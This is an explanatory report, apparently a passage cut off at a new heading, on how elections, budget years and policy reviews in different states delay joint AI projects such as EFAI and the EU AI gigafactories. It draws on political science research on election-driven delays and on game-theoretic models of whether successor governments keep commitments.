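# Joint multinational development of AI under mismatched elections, budgets and policy schedules

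## Joint AI projects and the calendars of the governments behind them

Several governments now plan to develop artificial intelligence (AI) together or to agree on common rules for its safety. Each holds elections, passes budgets and revises policy on its own recurring schedule, called its decision cycle. A joint project is a technology programme that several states fund and govern together, and it can go ahead only while the partners it depends on keep agreeing to it. The partners' decision cycles rarely line up. One partner may be weeks from an election when another has the money ready, and a third may have promised five years of support but have legal permission to spend for only one. Military programmes such as the fighter project GCAP and the submarine pact AUKUS have faced this problem for years, and AI changes faster than most governments can budget for.

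### What states can share

States that cooperate on AI may share an AI system, the compute to build one, or safety standards. These require very different things from a government.

Countries that share an AI system pay for one model and control it together. In the ambitious version, this is a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the best current performance. Training costs, unlike running costs, do not grow with the number of users, so ten countries can split a training bill that each would otherwise pay alone. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projected that a single leading training run would cost about $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028. It extrapolated from past growth and warned that the numbers are rough.

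Compute is the processing capacity for training and running AI models, mostly specialised chips called GPUs. States can share compute and still build separate models on it. European states already do so through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, an example of a joint body, which is an organisation that states set up to run a joint project. EuroHPC has a budget of €8.2 billion, 14 supercomputers and 38 participating countries, and Canada is due to join, according to UA.News' *Canada to join EU supercomputer network*.

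Safety standards need little common money, but each state must write similar rules into its own law and keep them similar. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 political leaders called in September 2026 for common standards and mandatory testing of frontier models, but the text is not binding and the leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. Some states also have an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and develops methods for doing so. The popular phrase "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory, covers different proposals. Some people who use it want a jointly built model, while others, Chatham House explains, want a laboratory that researches safety and builds no AI systems of its own.

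No group of states appears to be training a frontier model together in early December 2026. The closest effort is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit laboratory that Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) puts its initial resources at more than €1 billion, roughly the projected price of one leading training run this year. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years, and the states plan to provide 100 million GPU hours a year, equivalent to running about 11,400 chips continuously, or slightly under half the number in Germany's Jupiter supercomputer. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes EFAI as a laboratory for frontier models. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays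 européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* lists different aims, including models of the physical world, simulation and tools for science, and gives the second quarter of 2027 as the start of operations. Outside Europe, Project Tapestry has coordinated training across four sites in two trials, as AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry expands sovereign artificial intelligence network to Vietnam and India* (2026) reported, but it is a consortium of organisations with no treaty between states.

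### How elections, budgets and reviews hold up a joint decision

An election can hold up a joint decision both before and after the vote. When polling day is close, ministers tend to put off commitments that would bind a successor, and in some countries they are expected to by convention. If no party wins a majority, it may be weeks or months before anyone has the authority to sign. In the meantime, the outgoing government usually stays on as a caretaker, which can run existing programmes but is reluctant to start new ones.

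Budgets create a legal obstacle. An appropriation is a legislature's legal permission to spend a given sum, often for one year. A minister who signs an agreement with other governments may still have no right to fund it. In the United States, the Antideficiency Act generally forbids officials from committing money that Congress has not yet appropriated. In Germany and France, parliament can authorise commitments for later years, but it must still vote on the cash for each of those years.

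The European Union's "AI gigafactories" are the best current example of how national budget calendars affect a joint AI project. EuroHPC and 18 member states intend to buy computing time together from up to seven of these very large data centres. Digital Skills and Jobs Platform lists the 18 states, which include France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain. EuroHPC JU explains that, under the amended EuroHPC regulation, the joint purchasing agreement should contain each state's commitment to finance its share of any gigafactory chosen on its territory. The governments had therefore signed, but their parliaments had not necessarily approved the money. EAIF (2026) had already warned in an industry letter in March that the tight timetable would be hard to fit with that year's national budgets.

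The call for bids for AI gigafactories opened on 30 July with a deadline of 12 November. By 22 October nobody had bid, and the Commission had moved the deadline to 3 December, according to Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). On 5 November the organisers extended the deadline again for one of the two groups of projects, to 4 February 2027, twelve weeks after the original date. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) says member states needed time to "complete their national budgetary procedures and submit financial commitments". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of digital policy, told journalists in Lisbon that the states had asked for the delay and that parliaments must decide according to their budget year, as Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta"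 atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende* reported.

Budget dates are probably not the whole explanation. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* relays an account in which three participants in the bidding process also doubted the business case, saying that very few companies want to rent capacity to train their own models. The larger projects have also been delayed, but for a different stated reason. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* gives 30 December as their latest deadline and says that bidders needed more time to prepare. A rough test of the cause is whether good bids arrive in February, once parliaments have voted. If they do, the budget year was a real obstacle; if they don't, weak demand becomes the better explanation.

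Spain called a general election for 29 November, four days before the application deadline then in force for a Spanish consortium that included the national government. It is easy to read too much into this coincidence. Infobae mentioned both dates without connecting them, and bidders from the other countries had not applied either.

Policy reviews are the least regular part of the decision cycle. A government that is rewriting its defence, industrial or AI strategy has a legitimate reason to sign nothing until it finishes, and a new government often orders a review of what it has inherited, as Washington did with AUKUS in 2025. Because no constitution fixes their dates, reviews are also the easiest part to speed up. The Commission had planned to receive a blueprint for AI in industry in March 2027 but received it on 30 November 2026 because AI was moving so quickly, according to IO+'s *Europe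 must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026).

### Eight calendars

The table covers seven states and the EU. Its entries follow from their constitutions, treaties and budget laws.

| | Election interval and next national vote | Fiscal year starts | Length of the spending plan | Who must approve multi-year commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | President every 4 years, House every 2; 7 November 2028 | 1 October | One year for most programmes | Congress |
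| United Kingdom | At most 5 years; by August 2029 | 1 April | Three years or more under a spending review; now to 2028–29 for running costs and 2029–30 for investment | The Treasury; the House of Commons votes the money each year |
| Japan | Lower house at most 4 years, half the upper house every 3; upper house in summer 2028, lower house possibly sooner | 1 April | One year | The Diet, normally for up to 5 years |
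| Germany | 4 years; early 2029 | 1 January | One year as a rule, within a non-binding five-year financial plan | The Bundestag, in the budget act |
| France | President every 5 years, National Assembly at most 5; presidential vote in spring 2027 | 1 January | One year, alongside multi-year programming laws that later budgets can depart from | Parliament, in the annual finance act |
| Italy | At most 5 years; by December 2027 | 1 January | Three years, revised annually | Parliament |
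| European Union | European Parliament every 5 years; June 2029 | 1 January | Seven years; the current plan ends in December 2027 | All member governments in the Council, with the European Parliament's consent |
| China | No competitive national election; new National People's Congress due in March 2028 | 1 January | One-year budget within a five-year plan, now 2026–2030 | Communist Party leadership and State Council; the National People's Congress gives formal approval |

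Some of these dates are firmer than others. American elections happen on schedule, and the European Parliament cannot dissolve itself early. A British or Japanese prime minister can bring about an early election, and the French and Italian presidents can dissolve parliament, so partners know only the latest possible election date in those countries. China has no change of ruling party to plan around, but the Party leadership sets priorities for five years at a time, and a foreign proposal that arrives in the middle of a plan may have to compete with projects already in it.

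In 2027, France elects a president in the spring, Italy must vote by December, and the EU has to settle its next seven-year budget before the current one ends. Two other founders of EFAI also have national elections, Finland in April and Poland in the autumn. EFAI expects to begin work in the same quarter as the Finnish and French elections. The French vote will replace Emmanuel Macron, who hosted the launch and cannot stand for a third consecutive term. Laboratories have opened in election years before, so the overlap does not prove there will be trouble. But each state still has to join the consortium that will hold the computing time, through its own national procedure, and Libnanews reports that nobody has yet published how many hours each will give.

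### Different dates, different lengths, different speeds

People who complain about mismatched political calendars usually have one of three problems in mind. The remedies differ, so the problems need separate names.

The simplest mismatch is between budget dates. Suppose Germany, Japan and the United States agree on 1 December to fund a laboratory. Japan's cabinet normally settles its draft budget in late December, so a quick ministry might get the money included for 1 April, four months after the agreement. The US president sends Congress a request early in the new year for the fiscal year that begins in October, ten months after the agreement. The Bundestag normally passes its budget in late November, so Germany would have to wait until the January after next, thirteen months after the agreement. These delays would differ even if all three governments wanted the project equally and kept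 their promises. A supplementary budget can shorten the wait, while a late vote in Congress can delay the US funding further.

Even if every fiscal year began on the same day, partners would still commit for different lengths of time. EFAI's private partners have pledged money for five years, while its seven founding states vote their budgets annually, for a total of 35 budgets over that period. If each budget carried an independent 2% chance of cutting or delaying a state's contribution, the chance of avoiding any cut or delay would be 0.98^35, or about 49%. The 2% is only an illustration, and real risks are not independent, because a recession can affect all seven states at once. Small annual risks still add up, however. EFAI's founders may have reduced the problem by offering time on publicly owned machines, since parliaments have often already paid for the hardware and need only fund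 its operation.

Besides their problem with dates, the gigafactories need public money for longer than current budgets run. Most of it is to come from the EU's next seven-year plan, according to EuroHPC JU (2026), and governments have not agreed on that plan. Quartz (2026) reported that only about €1 billion of the EU's share was secure; Fakti.bg gives the promised total as €5 billion. Firm budget commitments cover the first phase of building. The second phase, which should multiply capacity by 2.5 to 3, depends on money that no one can yet commit. A company that bids now risks governments later deciding not to fund that phase. Abecassis and colleagues had listed short-term funding among the pitfalls that a multinational AI partnership should avoid.

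Governments differ in how quickly they reach a decision once they have started. A single executive can act within days. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its Mythos model, less than two weeks after the company had announced wider access for institutions in fifteen partner countries. The government later lifted the order. This episode is one reason other states want their own models, but their joint response is slower. The president of the European Commission announced the gigafactories in February 2025, and the organisers expect to choose the winners in early 2027. Operation should follow within 18 months, so the first may open some three and a half years after the announcement.

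Governments also move at different speeds, depending on the country and the kind of decision. Kazakhstan's AI minister visited Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica, the US-led group on AI supply chains, and three weeks later went to Shanghai, where Kazakhstan became a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organisation, according to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*. A state can join a group this quickly when membership commits it to little spending. Treaties take longer. A British government can normally ratify one after the text has lain before Parliament for 21 sitting days without objection. In the United States, a formal treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, and the Senate has no deadline for voting.

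## How an approaching election slows an agreement

Even a government that can ratify a treaty within weeks may not want to decide anything just before an election. Political scientists explain this in several ways, and they disagree about which agreements an approaching election slows down and whether it speeds some up.

### Why a government might wait

The simplest explanation is that governments put off unpopular decisions. Voters pay most attention to what a government has done lately, so ministers bring forward popular spending and leave painful measures until after polling day. *Negotiating under Political Uncertainty* (Kleine and Minaudier, 2019) cites research showing that Latin American governments avoided devaluing their currencies right before a vote. On this account, an election delays a joint project only if the project is unpopular. Governments might even agree sooner to a laboratory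 that promises jobs.

An election can also change how much a government is able to concede. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game. Leaders bargain with each other abroad while bargaining at home with the parties, agencies and interest groups whose consent they need. Putnam called the deals that would win this consent a country's win-set. Two countries can agree only on a deal that is in both win-sets.

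Suppose two countries are splitting the cost of a laboratory. Country A's parliament will accept a share of up to 60% and country B's will accept up to 55%, so they can agree on any share for A between 45% and 60%. As an election approaches in A, its government can no longer defend paying more than 50%. A deal is still possible, and it will be cheaper for A than most of the deals available before. But if A's limit falls to 40%, no deal is possible. The same election can therefore help A's negotiators or prevent an agreement, depending on how far it shrinks A's win-set.

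Rickard and Caraway (2014), in *International negotiations in the shadow of national elections*, found this kind of advantage in loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble and often asks for economic reforms in return. Governments that negotiated a loan within six months before a democratic election got less stringent conditions on labour-market reform, all else equal. The data cover loans that went ahead, so they don't show how often governments waited until after an election to approach the IMF. Other research that Kleine and Minaudier cite suggests governments did prefer to wait.

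Kleine and Minaudier's own explanation applies even to agreements that few voters care about. In a tight race, a government tries to keep its position vague so as not to lose any group of voters, and an international agreement makes its position public. In their example, a prime minister who lets through a deal to liberalise the wine trade may find it harder to campaign as a protector of domestic industry. It is safest to commit to nothing until after the election. If this is right, delays should be longer when the race is tighter and when the election is in a large country, because few agreements can go ahead without the large countries.

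An approaching election could also cause similar delays for two simpler reasons. Ministers who are campaigning have less time to negotiate, and their partners may hesitate to sign with a government that could soon lose office, since its successor might want to renegotiate. Kleine and Minaudier doubt that either matters much in EU law-making, where officials do most of the negotiating and national courts can enforce a law as soon as it is published. Both are more plausible for a joint project that ministers negotiate in person and parliaments must fund.

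Foreign partners sometimes have a reason to hurry instead. If they prefer the current government to the opposition, they will want a decision while that government is still in office. In Melnick and Smith's formal model (*International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections*, 2022), a partner can also use an offer made before the vote to influence the election.

### What happened to 14,396 EU proposals

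EU law-making is a good test of these ideas because it produces hundreds of decisions a year under similar rules. Kleine and Minaudier followed 14,396 proposals for EU laws that the European Commission introduced between 1976 and 2006, and compared their progress with the dates of 139 national elections in 27 member states. They looked at the 60 days before each election. They classed an election as close if the largest party finished less than five percentage points ahead of the second, and 58 elections were close. They classed Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Spain as large states and the other 22 as small.

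They measured the adoption hazard, the chance that governments decide a pending proposal on a given day if they have not decided it before. (A few proposals ended in rejection or withdrawal, and these counted as decisions too.) Their method, a Cox regression, estimates by what factor an approaching election multiplies this chance. In simplified form, with one kind of election, the model is:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp[(β + γ ln t) × E(t) + controls]

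Here t is the number of days since the Commission introduced the proposal. The ordinary hazard for a proposal of that age, h₀(t), can rise and fall in any pattern. E(t) is 1 during the 60 days before an election and 0 at other times. The term γ ln t lets the effect of an election change as the proposal gets older. The full model has four variables like E(t), one each for close and non-close elections in large and small states.

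The controls include the voting rule, the number of member states, the European Parliament's role, the type of law and the backlog of other proposals. They also include August, when work in Brussels nearly stops. Thirteen of the 58 close elections took place in September or October, so without this control the summer slowdown could have been mistaken for an election effect.

The table converts the estimates into percentage changes in the adoption hazard, compared with a time when no election is near.

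| Election within the next 60 days | Proposal just introduced | After 100 days | After 300 days | After 500 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close, large state | −59% | −36% | −28% | −25% |
| Close, small state | −33% | −7% | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Not close, large state | −28% | −15% | −11% | −10% |
| Not close, small state | −25% | −19% | −18% | −17% |

Close elections in large states slowed decisions the most, as Kleine and Minaudier expected. The 36% figure is probably the most useful, since the median proposal took 118 days. Requiring unanimity instead of majority voting has almost exactly the same effect. The election effect is larger only for proposals less than about 100 days old, although Kleine and Minaudier describe it as the larger of the two. August has a far greater effect than either, cutting the hazard by 94% for a proposal of that age.

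The small-state results fit the theory badly. After 100 days, elections that were not close slowed decisions more than close ones did, the opposite of what should happen if governments keep quiet to protect a narrow lead. Distraction may explain this better, because ministers campaign in safe races too. Kleine and Minaudier acknowledge that they have not yet separated the possible mechanisms.

Results for single countries are more erratic. A close election in Germany cut the hazard by 68%, but one in Poland was associated with an 84% increase. For Lithuania, the estimate implies that a close election multiplied the chance of deciding a newly introduced proposal by about 750 billion. Lithuania joined the EU only in 2004 and had few elections before the data end, so this estimate rests on very little data. Estimates for individual small countries are weak evidence.

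A weak economy could cause both close races and slow agreements. When Kleine and Minaudier added economic growth to the model, the effect of a close large-state election on new proposals fell from 59% to 28%. They call the change slight, but it halves the number people are most likely to quote. The estimate at 100 days is much steadier, falling from 36% to 28% with the growth control and staying between 28% and 43% in all their other versions that separate large states from small ones. In one of those versions, they left out early elections, which governments can time to suit themselves and which made up 49% of the total, and the reduction at 100 days was 31%.

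Almost all EU proposals eventually become law, so these figures describe delay and cannot show how many agreements an election prevents. The data also begin with a formal proposal, after the Commission has done much of the preparation. States still deciding whether to set up a joint laboratory have no such proposal, and no permanent institution to keep the subject on the agenda.

### When countries ratify treaties

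Elections also affect when countries ratify treaties they have already signed. Cazals and Sauquet (2013), in *When does cooperation win and why?*, used another Cox regression to study when 98 countries ratified 48 global environmental treaties between 1976 and 1999. They included a country only for years when it had competitive elections. The published version, *How do elections affect international cooperation?*, covers 41 treaties and also finds that ratification follows a cycle around elections.

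Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, were 31% more likely to ratify an environmental treaty on a given day between six and twelve months after an election than at times further from a vote. Developing countries were 36% more likely to ratify in the six months before an election. According to Cazals and Sauquet, this is because these treaties impose costs on industry in rich countries, while developing countries often have lighter obligations and can hope for aid, investment or diplomatic support in return. Leaders who expect such rewards want them before polling day.

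This supports the idea that governments delay what is unpopular and bring forward what helps them. It fits less well with a general reluctance to take positions during a campaign, although Cazals and Sauquet did not separate close races from safe ones. The effect on AI projects may depend largely on how voters see them. France hosted the launch of EFAI only months before a presidential election, which suggests that a government can be happy to announce a new laboratory at such a time. It might be less willing to announce a treaty that subjects its own AI companies to foreign inspectors.

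The OECD finding is the weaker of the two. The increase was not statistically significant over the whole year after an election, and it appeared only when Cazals and Sauquet split the year in half. They did so because a new government needs time to appoint ministers and settle its priorities. When a different party took power, ratification was about 60% less likely in the first six months. Re-elected leaders may also wait. In a master's thesis, *Electoral Cycles and Environmental Cooperation*, Werth found that they postponed ratification further into the new term. The result for developing countries held up under another definition of democracy, and the effect rose to 45% when Cazals and Sauquet counted only elections to the branch of government that ratifies treaties.

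### From percentages to days

The 36% cut in the daily chance of a decision lasts only two months, which limits the delay it can cause. Suppose that the ordinary hazard is constant and that a close election in a large state multiplies it by 0.643, the 100-day estimate, for 60 days. Those 60 days are then equivalent to 60 × 0.643, or about 39, ordinary days, so a proposal still pending on polling day has lost about 21 days. With the 500-day estimate, the loss is 15 days. Even if governments decided nothing during the campaign, the loss could not exceed 60 days.

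The loss would be smaller if governments caught up after the vote. In 2013 Ireland, then chairing the EU's Council of Ministers, postponed talks on car emission limits ahead of the German election, and the governments adopted the limits soon after Angela Merkel won. Kleine and Minaudier open their article with this episode, but the race was not close by their definition, because Merkel's party finished almost 16 points ahead.

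Their own estimate of the total delay is much higher. They calculate that pending elections may have delayed EU laws by 6,937 years in all, and Kleine (2018), in *National elections in a globalizing world*, repeats the figure as more than 6,000 years. That is about 535 days for each of the 4,731 affected proposals, which a 60-day slowdown cannot produce. The calculation in effect treats the election as pending for a proposal's entire life. At 21 days each, the total would be about 280 years.

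A three-week delay rarely matters for an ordinary law, because a text that misses one meeting can pass at the next. But a funding agreement that slips from mid-December to early January misses the Japanese cabinet's draft budget, so a three-week delay can become a year-long one. EU legislative data cannot capture this effect, and the estimate also leaves out the months after an election, when a new government may be slow to act. A nine-month delay like the one in the GCAP fighter programme is therefore too long to attribute to the run-up to a vote alone.

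The more partners an agreement has, the more often at least one of them is close to an election. If five countries each vote every four years on unrelated dates, each spends 60 days out of 1,461, or 4.1% of the time, in the last two months before a vote. The chance that none of them is in that period on a random day is 0.959⁵, or 81%, so at least one is in it 19% of the time. If governments become cautious six months ahead, that share rises to 1 − 0.875⁵, or 49%. If all five countries voted on the same day, the shares would be 4% and 12.5%.

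More partners make this worse. In a group of seven countries, the number that founded EFAI, at least one would be within 60 days of a vote 25% of the time, and within six months of one 61% of the time. Actual election dates are not random, and their spacing can make the overall exposure worse than the average. For example, if five countries' six-month periods never overlapped, they would cover 62.5% of a four-year cycle.

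These percentages measure how often an election is near, not how much decision time is lost. If every partner is large, every race is close and the 36% reduction applies, five countries with separate calendars would lose about 7% of their decision time (36% of 19%), and five with a shared calendar would lose about 1.5%. This also assumes that several elections at once are no worse than one, which Kleine and Minaudier did not test.

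### Planning around elections

Kleine and Minaudier suggest that governments could save a lot of time by scheduling negotiations away from elections. Kleine later used Brexit as a warning. In March 2017, Britain gave formal notice that it was leaving the EU, which started a two-year negotiating period. The Netherlands, France, Germany and Britain all held elections that year, and Kleine, writing in 2018, thought the talks were dangerously close to failing.

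The Brexit negotiators reached a withdrawal agreement in November 2018, four months before the deadline, but the House of Commons then rejected it three times. Putnam calls it involuntary defection when a government wants to keep its promise but cannot get the deal approved at home. The most damaging election was called by Theresa May, the British prime minister, weeks after she gave notice that Britain would leave the EU. She lost her majority, and with it the votes she later needed to pass the agreement. A timetable drawn up in advance could not have avoided this election, because nobody had called it yet.

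Cazals and Sauquet accept that no date will suit every country, but think organisers could choose one that suits the most important countries, and that this is easier for regional agreements than for global ones. Waiting for such a date could take too long. The next long stretch without a national election in France, Italy or Germany begins in early 2028, so a project ready to sign now would have to wait more than a year to avoid delays that probably amount to a few weeks each. Moving a signing by a month or two makes more sense, especially if that also gets the project into a partner's next budget.

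Officials can finish legal texts and cost estimates during a campaign. Kleine is right that handing the talks to officials does little to solve the problem, because elected ministers must still make the final decision and have the same reasons to delay it. But if this work is complete, a new minister can sign within weeks of taking office instead of within a year.

A bolder idea is to move the elections themselves. Kleine mentions this as an option for the large democratic members of an international organisation, but notes the constitutional obstacles. In *European Election Day*, a report on a Geneva workshop, Mallard (2017) worked through several versions for the EU. These ranged from two countries taking part to all 27, with votes on one day or within a couple of months. In one intermediate version, three groups of nine countries would take turns voting, one group every 18 months, and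 each government would serve four and a half years. If all 27 countries voted independently every four and a half years, at least one would be within 60 days of an election 63% of the time, compared with 11% under the three-group system.

Mallard (2018) argues that a shared electoral calendar would speed up the EU's Council, where governments often put off decisions until the next national election, but does not measure the time saved. The workshop participants wanted a bottom-up process, which two or three leaders might begin by dissolving their parliaments at the same time. A domestic law, a constitutional amendment or a treaty could then make the arrangement permanent. If a government fell early, its successor would serve a shorter or longer term to return to the shared calendar. Much of the workshop's case was about democracy, since voters in different countries could debate the same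 European questions at once and elect governments with a common mandate.

*Optimum Electoral Areas* (Sapir and Sekkat, 1995) models countries whose governments adjust economic policy around elections. It finds that two countries gain more from a shared electoral calendar when each one's policies greatly benefit the other and when economic shocks affect both in the same way. These gains come from the effects of economic policy, so they are not evidence that a shared calendar would help the two governments reach agreements faster.

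The case for a shared election calendar looks weak for a joint AI project. In the five-country example, it saves about 5% of decision time, even if every race is close and every partner is large. Some countries would have to amend their constitutions, and prime ministers would have to give up much of their freedom to call early elections. Voting together would also mean that all the governments that negotiated an agreement could lose office on the same day.

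## Whether commitments survive a change of government

An agreement can remain in force after the governments that signed it leave office. But their successors may have opposed it before the election, and partner countries have few ways to force them to keep paying. Game theorists have worked out when a leader should keep a promise to another country, and when a successor should keep a predecessor's promise.

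### Why a leader might stop paying

Suppose two governments decide in each round of a long game whether to pay into a joint laboratory. If both pay, each gets a benefit worth 3. If only one pays, it gets nothing and the other gets 5. If neither pays, each gets 1. This is a prisoners' dilemma, because in any single round each government does better by withholding its money, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both pay than if neither does.

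Repetition can solve the problem. Suppose each government pays until the other cheats and then never pays again. A leader who values the next round at a fraction d of the current one, her discount factor, compares two sums:

Keep paying: 3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d)

Cheat now: 5 + d + d² + … = 5 + d/(1 − d)

Paying is at least as good as cheating when d is 0.5 or more, so a leader whose d is 0.9 keeps her promise. Elections between rounds can change this. If she has an even chance of winning each one and cares about the laboratory only while in office, she values the next round 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 times as much as the current one. Paying is then worth 5.45 to her and cheating 5.82, so she cheats.

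This result is fragile. If she gives the laboratory's benefits after she leaves office even 3% of the weight she gives them while in power, she goes back to paying, provided she expects her successors to pay too. The result also depends on her facing an election after every round. If payments are annual and elections come every four years, the same leader pays even in the last year of her term, when paying is worth 9.91 to her and cheating 7.30, because her partner can retaliate the next year and, if she wins, she bears the consequences for a whole term.

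Uncertainty about re-election is on its own a weak reason to expect a government to break its promises. The risk is greater if partners take years to notice that a country is paying too little, or if the leader cannot stand again and doesn't care what happens after leaving office.

### When voters punish cheating, and when they reward it

Voters can restore cooperation even in the harsher version, where an election follows every round. A leader no longer gains from cheating if it cuts their chance of winning each later election from 50% to below about 35%.

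Voters have a selfish reason to replace a leader who has cheated other governments if those governments blame the leader and not the country. McGillivray and Smith's *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* analyses a strategy in which governments refuse to work with a leader who has cheated them but will work with her replacement. In the laboratory example, a country gets a payoff of 1 per round while it keeps the leader who cheated, and can return to 3 if it replaces her.

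Conconi and Sahuguet (2009), in *Policymakers' horizon and the sustainability of international cooperation*, show that elections can make cooperation easier than it would be between permanent rulers, because an elected leader who cheats may lose her job as well as the benefits of cooperation.

*Electoral Incentives, Term Limits, and the Sustainability of Peace* (Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi, 2017) models war and peace with leaders who still care about their country after leaving office and gain an extra Z from each term they serve. With the laboratory's payoffs, a ruler whom voters cannot remove needs a discount factor of at least 0.5 to keep cooperating. If voters always re-elect leaders who cooperate and always dismiss those who cheat, the minimum falls to 2/(4 + Z), or 0.25 when Z is 4.

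The minimum returns to 0.5 for a leader in her last permitted term, because voters can no longer reward or punish her. Conconi and colleagues had earlier found a matching pattern in data on 177 countries since 1816. Democracies rarely fought each other, but pairs in which at least one leader faced a binding term limit were as prone to conflict as pairs that included an autocracy. However, voters follow wars far more closely than research budgets. Few people would vote out a government for underfunding a foreign laboratory, and if cheating doesn't affect the vote, the minimum stays at 0.5 for every leader.

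The timing of elections matters more in an earlier version of the 2009 paper. In *Re-election Incentives and the Sustainability of International Cooperation*, Sahuguet and Conconi (2005) assumed that the two countries' leaders begin and end their terms at different times, and found that full cooperation was possible only if leaders could stand for re-election. The published abstract omits this claim but keeps a warning about voters with short memories.

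If voters judge leaders mainly on recent results, two leaders with different election dates can help each other in a way that leaves both countries worse off. In the laboratory example, each could withhold money just before her own election and collect 5, while the other pays and gets nothing. They then swap roles before the other's election. Each country averages 2.5 per round when it could have had 3, but both leaders face the voters after a good year. If the elections fell on the same day, both leaders would withhold at once and get 1, so the trade would fail. Sahuguet and Conconi conclude that term limits may help when election dates differ, because a leader who cannot run again has no reason to ask for the favour.

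A term limit can either weaken cooperation or protect it, depending on how far back voters look. For example, a partner might do another government a favour by quietly accepting a late payment in an election year. That could be harmless if the money arrives afterwards, but damaging if every partner expects the same treatment.

### Deals that a successor can reopen

A new leader can keep an agreement, break it, or ask for better terms. Melnick and Smith model this with two periods separated by an election. A foreign government offers a deal to a country's leader, who accepts or refuses. The country then votes, and the winner can try to renegotiate.

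The deal sets how much the country concedes, which could also represent its share of a project's costs. The three possible deals, A, B and C, have concessions of 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The foreign government prefers C to B, B to A, and any deal to none. At home, a "dove" values cooperation at 1/2 and a "hawk" at 1/4. A concession of size x lowers a deal's value to either of them by x², and having no deal is worth zero.

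| Deal before the election | Value to the dove | Value to the hawk | Result if the dove wins | Result if the hawk wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | C | B |
| A | 0.50 | 0.25 | A | A |
| B | 0.39 | 0.14 | B | B |
| C | 0.06 | −0.19 | C | A |

The hawk can reopen deal C because she would rather have nothing than keep it. Knowing this, the foreign government gives her deal A. She would also like to improve deal B, but nobody would believe a threat to leave it, because it is still worth 0.14 to her. The dove cannot credibly threaten to leave any of the three.

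The foreign government therefore takes a risk if it demands the most a friendly leader will accept. Deal C is the best it can get today, but if the hawk wins, it will get its worst deal, whereas deal B would have lasted under either leader. If the deal itself doesn't affect the vote and the periods before and after the election matter equally, Melnick and Smith's formulas imply that the foreign government should still demand C unless the hawk has more than a 75% chance of winning. If the later period matters three times as much, that threshold falls to 50%.

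It can also refuse to make any deal before the vote. With these numbers, waiting is better only if the later period matters at least eight times as much as the earlier one. That would be true if the election were less than six months away and the next term lasted four years.

Exit terms, meaning the notice and payments required of a state that leaves, would change these results. If leaving reduced the hawk's payoff by 0.2, she would keep deal C, and the foreign government would have no reason to offer her anything better. The model includes no such penalty, and it also omits the loss from abandoning a half-built laboratory.

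#### Why a hawk might accept worse terms

Hawks usually get better terms because they are more willing to walk away. Melnick and Smith show that an election can reverse this advantage when voters look ahead to what each candidate would negotiate next.

In a race that would otherwise be even, a hawk in office who signs deal B has a 50% chance of winning, because she and her dovish rival would both keep it. If she signs nothing, her chance rises to 83%, because voters expect her to get deal B after the election and the dove to get the costlier deal C. If she signs deal C, her chance rises to 94%, because voters know that she would turn it into deal A while the dove would have to keep it. A hawk who cares mostly about winning therefore refuses deal B, even though she likes it, and may sign deal C despite disliking it.

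Melnick and Smith themselves doubt that hawks often sign bad deals. Voters would have to reward a leader for signing a deal because they expect her to undo it. It is easier to believe that hawks refuse to sign, because a government that campaigns on being tough abroad has an obvious reason to leave a dispute open until after the vote.

The results are more ordinary when voters simply judge the deal itself. Signing deal C lowers a dove's chance of re-election by 19 percentage points if the median voter shares the hawk's view of cooperation, and raises it by about 6 points if the median voter shares the dove's view.

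#### Generous terms as insurance

In *Reelection and Renegotiation*, Buisseret and Bernhardt (2018) model a foreign government that pays the home government to carry out a project. The agreed payment becomes the starting point for talks after the election. If the deal does not affect the vote, the two governments sign before the election whenever the project is already worthwhile to them. The chance of a new government does not change this decision.

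If voters do respond to the deal, a nearby election helps a friendly government. The foreign side may pay that government more than necessary, hoping that voters will keep the party that would preserve such a good arrangement. The two may even sign a deal that loses them money in the short run. A hostile government, by contrast, signs only if the election is far enough off, because a good deal would reduce voters' need for a tough negotiator and so help its opponents.

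In both models, hostile governments have reasons to put off a deal before an election, but the models differ on whether friendly ones do. One possible reason is that Melnick and Smith allow only a few fixed deals, while Buisseret and Bernhardt allow payments of any size and let circumstances change after the vote. Buisseret and Bernhardt point out that their account better fits the finding that governments got easier labour-market conditions on IMF loans shortly before elections.

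Negotiators often tell foreign partners that they need better terms to satisfy hardliners at home, but a more extreme opposition can weaken this argument. If the opposition becomes so extreme that it is unlikely to win, the foreign government has less to fear from it and may offer less.

Governments that challenged agreements they inherited have had mixed results. A Conservative government took Britain into the European Economic Community in 1973. Labour won power the next year and renegotiated the terms of membership. It obtained concessions, and Britain stayed in. The Greek party Syriza reopened talks on the country's bailout in 2015, nearly took Greece out of the euro and failed to get better terms. Donald Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and promised a more comprehensive one, but Iran did not give him the quick improvement that the hawk gets in Melnick and Smith's model. Everyone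 in that model knows which threats are real, whereas an actual government can misjudge how much its partner will concede, and both can lose a deal that they preferred to having none.

### Signing a treaty to bind the next government

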